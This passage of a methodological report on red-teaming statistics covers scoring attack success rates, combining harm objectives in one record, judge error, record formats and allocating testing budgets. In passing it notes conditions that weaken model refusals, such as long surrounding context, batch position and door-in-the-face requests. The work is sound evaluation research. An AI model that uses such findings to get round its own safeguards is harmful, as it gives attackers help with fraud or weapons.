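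Partial credit still leaves a harm score ambiguous. A score of 48.4% could mean that GPT-4o finished about half of the tasks or that it got about halfway through all of them. If its refused runs had all scored zero, the others would have averaged about 95%, above its 89.9% on the benign twins. Either some refused runs earned credit for steps before the refusal, or GPT-4o tended to refuse the harder tasks.

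A run can also earn most of the credit without doing the harm. In the passport task, an agent that passes three of the four checks but writes to the wrong address scores 75% and orders no passport. The share of checks passed shows how far agents get, but not how often attackers succeed. To measure that, a tester would decide in advance which checks are essential to the harm and calculate the share of runs that pass all of them. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, since a run can do the harm and still miss an open-ended check.

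Low scores also need care because they may reflect a model's failure to carry out the task. The developers noticed that Llama 3.1 models often failed to write valid tool calls, which may help explain Llama-3.1-8B's high safety score on AgentHarm in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### FORTRESS's rubric questions

In FORTRESS, three judge models vote yes or no on each rubric question for a prompt. The risk score is the percentage of a prompt's questions that get a majority of yes votes, averaged over the 500 public prompts.

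Knight and colleagues tested 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025. The risk score averaged 42.35 and ranged from 14.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 21.8% of the benign counterparts, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.6%. When the team took the highest score that any model received on each prompt, as if an attacker could always choose the weakest model for that prompt, the average rose to 89.0.

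The risk score is another form of partial credit, with every question counting equally. Lee and colleagues changed that in their Korean extension by giving each question a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its severity. In a rubric with four questions of weight 1 and two of weight 3, the weighting can reverse the order of two responses:

| Response | Equal weights | Severity weights |
|---|---|---|
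| Meets the four mild criteria | 67% | 40% |
| Meets the two severe criteria | 33% | 60% |

The severity weights seem closer to what matters, but they are less reliable than the verdicts. Each weight depends on the type of harm a question covers, and two human annotators who sorted 97 questions by type reached a kappa of only 0.57. When two annotators judged whether responses met the criteria, kappa was 0.87.

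Lee and colleagues' main finding was that most models gave less harmful responses to the Korean versions of prompts than to the English ones. They also checked whether this depended on the scoring rule by dropping the weights and counting a response as harmful if it met any criterion. The pattern remained. This is good evidence that the direction of the language effect doesn't depend on the rule, but it doesn't show that the two rules would rank the models in the same order.

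Keeping each FORTRESS prompt within one domain makes the dataset easier to filter. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) could get tests on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons by filtering FORTRESS for its 180 prompts in that domain. If each record had paired a weapons objective with a fraud objective, the filtered set would also have included the fraud objectives.

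### Testing objectives alone and together

The remaining reason to put independent harms in one record is that they may affect each other. An experiment could measure this by sending the objectives separately and then together, using the same models and judge. No published study appears to have compared the results with what would be expected if the objectives did not affect each other, whether for multi-intent requests, compound requests or batches. The closest work is Kim and colleagues' count of harmful questions per batch.

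Suppose objectives A and B each succeed 10% of the time alone. If neither affects the other, at least one should succeed in 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of combined records. An observed rate of 35% would be far too high. But a gap between the observed rate and 19% can have two causes, because the rate of at least one success is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If both success rates stay at 10%, P(A and B) can be anything from 0 to 10%, so the rate at which at least one objective succeeds must lie between 10% and 20%. A rate of 12% could mean that the two successes tend to occur in the same records. A rate of 35% would mean that combining the objectives had changed how the model responds to them, because the two success rates would have to add up to at least 35%, raising their average from 10% to at least 17.5%.

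A tester who records a separate verdict for each objective can check this by comparing A's success rate alone with its rate when paired with B. Real objectives also differ in difficulty, so the prediction for each pair should be based on the success rates of its own two objectives, measured by running each one alone repeatedly.

**Length.** A combined message is longer than a single one, and length can matter by itself. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was safe every time when the request stood alone, but only 55% of the time when 64,000 tokens of other text surrounded it. The experiment therefore needs a third condition, in which a harmless request of the same length and format takes the place of the second objective. These invented results show why:

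| How the tester sends objective A | A's success rate |
|---|---|
| Alone | 10% |
| With a harmless request | 19% |
| With objective B | 19% |

If B's results were the same and the two succeeded independently, about 34% of combined records would have at least one success. B's harmfulness would not have contributed to that figure, because any second request has the same effect. The response length limit matters too, because two answers need more room than one, and cutting off the second would make it look safer.

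Half of the combined records should put A first and half should put B first. In batches of seven, Kim and colleagues saw the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B vary between 5% and 48% depending on the harmful question's position. In a conversation, an earlier refusal can also change the response to a later request, and the direction of this effect may depend on the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a persuasion technique in which a large request is followed by a smaller one. The technique backfires on some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so averaging over models could hide opposite effects.

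That study also has a useful rule for choosing items. The team made each small request four times without any lead-up, and counted it as "movable" for a given model only if the model sometimes refused and sometimes didn't. An objective that always fails on its own can show an increase in success rate but not a decrease, so an experiment on how objectives affect one another needs objectives that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on their own.

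**Judge error.** A judge that makes the same mistakes in every condition does limited damage, because its errors affect both the single records and the prediction. The damage is greater when the judge makes more mistakes on combined responses. Suppose the true success rates stay at 10% and the judge is perfect on single responses, but it wrongly marks 10.4% of the failures in combined responses as successes. If its errors are independent, the measured rate of at least one success will be 35%, although the model hasn't changed.

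Judges respond to changes of form. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges each rate the same responses in six languages. The judges' self-consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, when they rated the safety of responses to requests about violence and similar harms.

The tester can reduce the problem by splitting each combined response into its two answers and showing the judge one answer and its objective at a time, without revealing the condition. Kim and colleagues did part of this by giving their judges the plain harmful request instead of the whole batch. People should then check a sample from every condition, also without knowing which condition each answer came from.

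**Pairing and sample size.** Each objective should appear in every condition so that it serves as its own control. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 120 high-risk requests, each written in four versions. If each objective also belongs to only one pair, the pairs share no material, and HarmBench's 400 behaviours would make 200 pairs. With one run of each pair, an observed rate of 35% would have a 95% interval from about 28% to 42%, clearly above the 20% limit. A tester would need about 530 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 25% from that limit, even if the single rates were known exactly.

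Whether a record should hold several objectives may also depend on which objectives the tester pairs. A request for a phishing email and a matching website might look like a legitimate project, while a request for help with two unrelated crimes might make the harm more obvious. The tester should report results for related and unrelated pairs separately, because a result for one kind wouldn't justify combining the other kind in one record.

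## Designing and reporting a dataset

Suppose a company adds a safeguard to its chat assistant and wants to know whether attackers now find it harder to get help with fraud and forged documents. It can build a dataset to answer this in six steps:

1. Write down the claim that the score must support.
2. Choose the unit that matches the claim.
3. Write objectives that could succeed or fail separately.
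4. Pilot them on a range of models.
5. Check the judge, the fit of any statistical model and the links between results.
6. Fix the scoring rule and the size of the dataset, then start the main run.

### From the claim to the scoring rule

The right unit depends on what the company wants to claim. To claim that an attacker is less likely to get any given piece of fraudulent material, it needs a success rate per objective. To claim that its staff will have fewer conversations to investigate, it needs a rate per conversation, computed from realistic conversations.

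The claim also determines whether to treat the objectives as a sample or as the whole list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the exact questions in a benchmark) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on all questions of that kind). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalizing to all such questions adds uncertainty from the builder's choice of questions. "The new safeguard makes fraud harder" is a claim about fraud requests in general, so the company should treat its objectives as a sample.

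Each objective should fit in one sentence that states the outcome the attacker wants and what the judge must see to count the attack as a success. If the sentence joins two outcomes with "and", but the attacker would be satisfied with either one, the author should split it into two objectives. Each objective should then get its own conversation, unless the dataset is meant to study conversations that mix harms.

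The pilot models should range from weakly to strongly guarded. Eight or ten models are enough to expose many faulty objectives. If every model complies with a request, the request may be harmless. If the safer models fail an objective more often than the less safe ones, the label or the judge may be wrong. The tester should also have two or more judges score the same responses, and compare results that share a conversation or template with results that don't.

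Ten models are too few to estimate how sharply each objective distinguishes between models, and may be too few even for simpler summaries. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model) and estimated how well differences between the models would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With a panel this small, the tester should report success rates and not use item response theory.

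The scoring rule has to be settled before the main run because different rules can produce very different rates from the same verdicts. Developers should register it in advance, along with the harm categories, target detection rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria that Kaur recommends registering.

### A record format

Giving each verdict on each objective its own row is the simplest way to keep every option open. In the three invented rows below, O1 is a phishing email and O2 is a fake medical certificate. The attacker pursues both in conversation C1, then tries O1 again in C2 with a different attack.

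| Verdict | Objective | Harm category | Attack method | Conversation | Attempt at objective | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | O1 | Fraud | M1 | C1 | 1 | J1 | 1 |
| V2 | O2 | Forgery | M1 | C1 | 1 | J1 | 0 |
| V3 | O1 | Fraud | M2 | C2 | 2 | J1 | 0 |

These rows are enough to compute a score at every level:

| Score | Successes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at objectives | V1, out of three verdicts | 33% |
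| Objectives achieved at least once | O1, but not O2 | 50% |
| Conversations, "any succeeded" | C1, but not C2 | 50% |
| Conversations, "all succeeded" | Neither | 0% |
| Conversations, "share" | Half of C1, none of C2 | 25% |
| Fraud attempts | V1, but not V3 | 50% |
| Forgery attempts | None | 0% |
| Attempts with method M1 | V1, but not V2 | 50% |
| Attempts with method M2 | None | 0% |

If the company had stored only "C1 succeeded, C2 failed", it could have computed only the "any succeeded" rate. An analyst can also use the conversation column to compute clustered standard errors.

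A second judge adds new rows with the same objective, conversation and attempt. Analysts then need to pick one judge or combine the judges' verdicts to avoid counting each attempt twice. The dataset should also link each row to the full transcript, the model version and settings, and the judge's exact instructions.

Existing tools come close to this format. Microsoft's *memory data types* documents the storage format of PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit. PyRIT requires exactly one objective in each complete attack specification. It stores the objective, the attack, the conversation and the targeted harm categories with each result, and attaches scores to individual responses. An attack's outcome can be a success, a failure or *undetermined*. The *undetermined* value is worth copying because counting a cut-off response or a technical error as a failure makes the model look safer.

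According to Microsoft's reference pages, PyRIT's database also stores a hash for each objective, a code computed from the objective's text. Matching hashes can identify exact duplicates, but two wordings of the same objective have different hashes, so someone still has to assign the objective identifiers by hand.

A smaller table is enough for some purposes, such as a quiz. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a statistics library built around a table with columns for the item, the model and the score, plus optional columns for a subset and a repeated sample. For red teaming, this table has no standard place for the conversation, the attack or the judge, so testers should keep a fuller table and export the smaller one from it.

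### Dividing a budget

Once the format is fixed, the company has to decide how many objectives to write and how many attempts to make at each. Psychometricians answer such questions with *generalizability theory*. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser introduced it in *Theory of Generalizability* (1963), which reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalise from an observation to a universe of observations. Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981) calls the 1963 paper the first article on the subject.

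Generalizability theory separates measurement error by source, such as the choice of questions and the choice of raters, whereas older reliability theory treats all error as one quantity. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) describes two stages. A *generalizability study* collects data and estimates how much variance comes from each source. A *decision study* uses these estimates to predict the error of other designs, including ones that nobody has run.

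Brennan gives a hypothetical example of a writing test in which raters mark essays on set topics. With three topics and two raters, the generalizability coefficient, which is analogous to reliability, is 0.74. If the examiner wants to generalize only to other raters and not to other topics, the coefficient rises to 0.88 with the same data, because the choice of topics no longer counts as error. In red teaming, models correspond to the writers, objectives to the topics, and judges to the raters.

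Suppose the company pilots 100 objectives on one model, with three attempts at each and one judge. Ten objectives succeed every time, nine succeed twice, 12 succeed once and 69 never succeed. That makes 60 successes in 300 attempts, so the ASR is 20%.

The variance *within* objectives measures how much results vary when the tester repeats an objective. The estimate is (3/2) × (1/3) × (2/3) = 1/3 for an objective with one or two successes in three attempts, and zero for the others. Since 21 of the 100 objectives had mixed results, the average is 0.07.

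The variance *between* objectives measures how much their underlying success rates differ. The 100 observed rates have a variance of about 0.113, but each is an average of only three attempts, so 0.07/3, or 0.023, of that is noise. Subtracting the noise leaves a variance between objectives of 0.09.

With n objectives and K attempts at each, the standard error of the ASR is

SE = √( σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nK) )

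which is the formula that Miller gives for language model evaluations. More objectives shrink both terms, while more attempts per objective shrink only the second. For a budget of 1,000 attempts:

| Objectives | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.031 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 |

With only 100 objectives, even unlimited attempts could not bring the standard error below 0.030. The formula assumes that the objectives are independent, so merging them into shared conversations or templates would usually make the true standard error larger.

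### When repeated attempts are worth buying

The table treats new objectives as free, but someone has to write and check them. If a new objective costs c_o and an attempt costs c_a, the most precise design for a given budget has

K = √( (σ²_within / σ²_between) × (c_o / c_a) )

attempts at each objective. At $50 per objective and $1 per attempt, K is about six. A budget of $10,000 then buys 178 objectives with six attempts each, for a standard error of 0.024. Spending the same money on single attempts buys 196 objectives and a standard error of 0.029.

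Repeated attempts reduce the standard error more when the company compares two models on the same objectives, because much of the variation between objectives cancels out. Suppose both models have the variances above and their per-objective success rates have a correlation of 0.8. The between-objective variance of the difference is 2 × 0.09 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.036, while the within-objective variance doubles to 0.14. With 100 objectives, going from one attempt to ten cuts the standard error of the difference from 0.042 to 0.022, but cuts the standard error of a single model's ASR only from 0.040 to 0.031.

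If the claim covers only the objectives on the list, the between-objective variance drops out of the standard error. Ten attempts at each of 100 objectives then give a standard error of 0.008, compared with 0.026 for one attempt at each. Repeated attempts are also necessary for estimating the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying. The pilot needs them too, because one attempt per objective is not enough to separate the variance between objectives from the variance between attempts at the same objective.

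The right balance between questions and repeats can differ between datasets with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the one about reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On the other, about logical fallacies, they varied less between questions but were less consistent on each one. Repeats would therefore help more on the fallacies task, which can't be seen from the averages alone.

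### Paying for more judges

Adding objectives can't remove error that comes from the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) focuses on judges that are harsher on one system than on another. If a dataset relies on a single judge with this bias, the comparison stays biased however many objectives the tester adds, and only adding judges reduces this part of the error.

Differences between judges can account for a large part of the variance in scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses another 16.7%. Using three judges and three versions of the judging instructions would cut the standard error by 49%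 compared with a single judgement per response, but would require nine times as many judgements. Using three judges, five versions and eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many judgements as the single-judgement design.

With only three judges, the estimate of how much judges vary in general is uncertain, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. A judge's strictness also has little effect on comparisons between models if it is the same for every model. But other work supports adding different judges before repeating the same one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) studies language models that rate how appropriate language learners' responses are. Running one judge five times raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings from two judges, each with two wordings of the instructions, raised it to 0.88.

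Messing's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, show why the pilot matters. Differences between questions within a subject contributed 72.2% of the variance, and asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation guided by a pilot.

### What published advice leaves out

Three published sets of advice cover most of what a red-team report should contain, but none has an entry for the number of objectives per record.

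Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

- define what the score measures, for example with a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals and constraints;
- make sure that the quantities under comparison are the same kind of quantity;
- check that the supposedly harmful prompts really are harmful;
- report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

A tester who carefully followed the advice on comparable quantities would probably notice if one dataset counted objectives and another counted conversations. But the formal framework assigns one goal to each base prompt and one verdict to each response. It has rules for combining repeated attempts at the same goal, but none for handling an attempt that pursues several goals.

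Stanford AIMS Lab's test specification sets a minimum number of items for each attack category but doesn't define how many objectives an item may contain. Two datasets with 50 fraud items each would both meet a minimum of 50, even if one held 50 objectives and the other 150. According to the chapter, testers should also report how they combined repeated attempts, and the same sentence could easily cover how they combined objectives.

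Kaur's template for reporting that a model had no failures is the most detailed, with 22 fields. A developer fills it in once for each combination of harm category and model. Its fields include the trial unit (a prompt, a campaign or a replication), the number of trials, the number of harmful results counted in that unit, the responses sampled per prompt, and the correlation within clusters. These fields would prevent many of the confusions in published scores. But a prompt that involves both fraud and forgery doesn't obviously belong under either category alone. The template's formula for the effective sample size also has a gap, because it accounts for repeated responses to a prompt but not for several objectives within each response.

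Four more lines would close the gap in all three:

- how many objectives each record holds, as a distribution if the number varies;
- the scoring rule, and whether the testers fixed it in advance;
- the success rate for each objective or harm category;
- the correlation between results from the same record.

For a dataset with single-objective records, one sentence can cover most of the reporting: "We made one attempt at each of 1,000 objectives, each in its own conversation, and 200 succeeded (20%, standard error 1.3 points)."

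### What the procedure costs

Separate verdicts mean more judging. For 500 conversations with three objectives each, a judge gives 1,500 verdicts instead of 500, and a panel of three judges gives 4,500. Automated judges make this practical, but people still need to check their verdicts.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a way to get more from a small number of human checks, called *prediction-powered inference*. An automated judge scores everything, people score a random sample, and the average disagreement on that sample corrects the total:

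Corrected ASR = judge's ASR on all verdicts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% on 1,500 verdicts. People check 200 of them and find ten false successes and two missed ones. The average correction is −8/200, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected ASR is 16%. If the verdicts are independent, its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 points for the human sample alone. The improvement is modest because the judge was wrong on 12 of the 200 checked verdicts. The company needs a separate human sample for each model, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

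The shortage of models is harder to fix with money. A developer comparing its last three releases has too few models to estimate item properties. It can take them from a larger public calibration, if one exists for the same objectives, attacks and judge. Otherwise it can run all three releases on identical objectives and compare the raw rates, which loses little.

Changing the unit also means that new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. If last year's ASR was 49% of conversations and this year's is 20% of objectives, a reader might credit the developer with an improvement that never happened. Bean and colleagues advise anyone who modifies a dataset to report results on the old version alongside the new one. The developer would run at least one model on both versions and publish both scores for a release or two, which roughly doubles the work of testing that model.

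### Rescoring an old dataset

A developer with an old multi-objective dataset may not need to run it again. If the transcripts still exist, the developer can list the objectives in each record, have a judge score each one, and enter the verdicts in the new format.

The list of objectives should come from the attacker's requests or written plan, and whoever writes it should not see the model's responses. Otherwise, they will tend to notice the harms that succeeded and overlook the ones the model refused, which raises the attack success rate (ASR). Ganguli's crowdworkers wrote down their plans before they started, so their transcripts are a natural starting point.

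The developer should then apply the old scoring rule to the new verdicts. Suppose the old report gave an ASR of 50% for 200 conversations with three objectives each, counting a conversation as a success if any objective succeeded. If the new verdicts also give about 50% under that rule, the change of judge has made little difference overall. If they give 40%, the judges disagree, and the developer should resolve the disagreement before comparing anything else. Suppose the new verdicts give 50%, and the attacker achieved one objective in 75 conversations, two in 20 and all three in five. Scored per objective, that is 130 successes out of 600, or 22%.

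Without transcripts, the old score gives only upper and lower limits on the success rate per objective. An "any succeeded" rate of 50% with three objectives per record means that between 17% and 50% of objectives succeeded. If the old report also shows that all three succeeded in 2.5% of conversations, the range narrows to between 18% and 34%. That may be enough to show that a new model with an ASR of 5% per objective is safer, provided the objectives, attacks and judging are comparable, but it can't distinguish between models with ASRs of 20% and 25%.

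The developer also can't learn from rescoring how the model would have responded to each objective alone. Finding out requires sending a sample of the objectives separately to the same model, if it is still available. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that many faults in published success rates can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers logged their data in great detail. They ran new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not enough.
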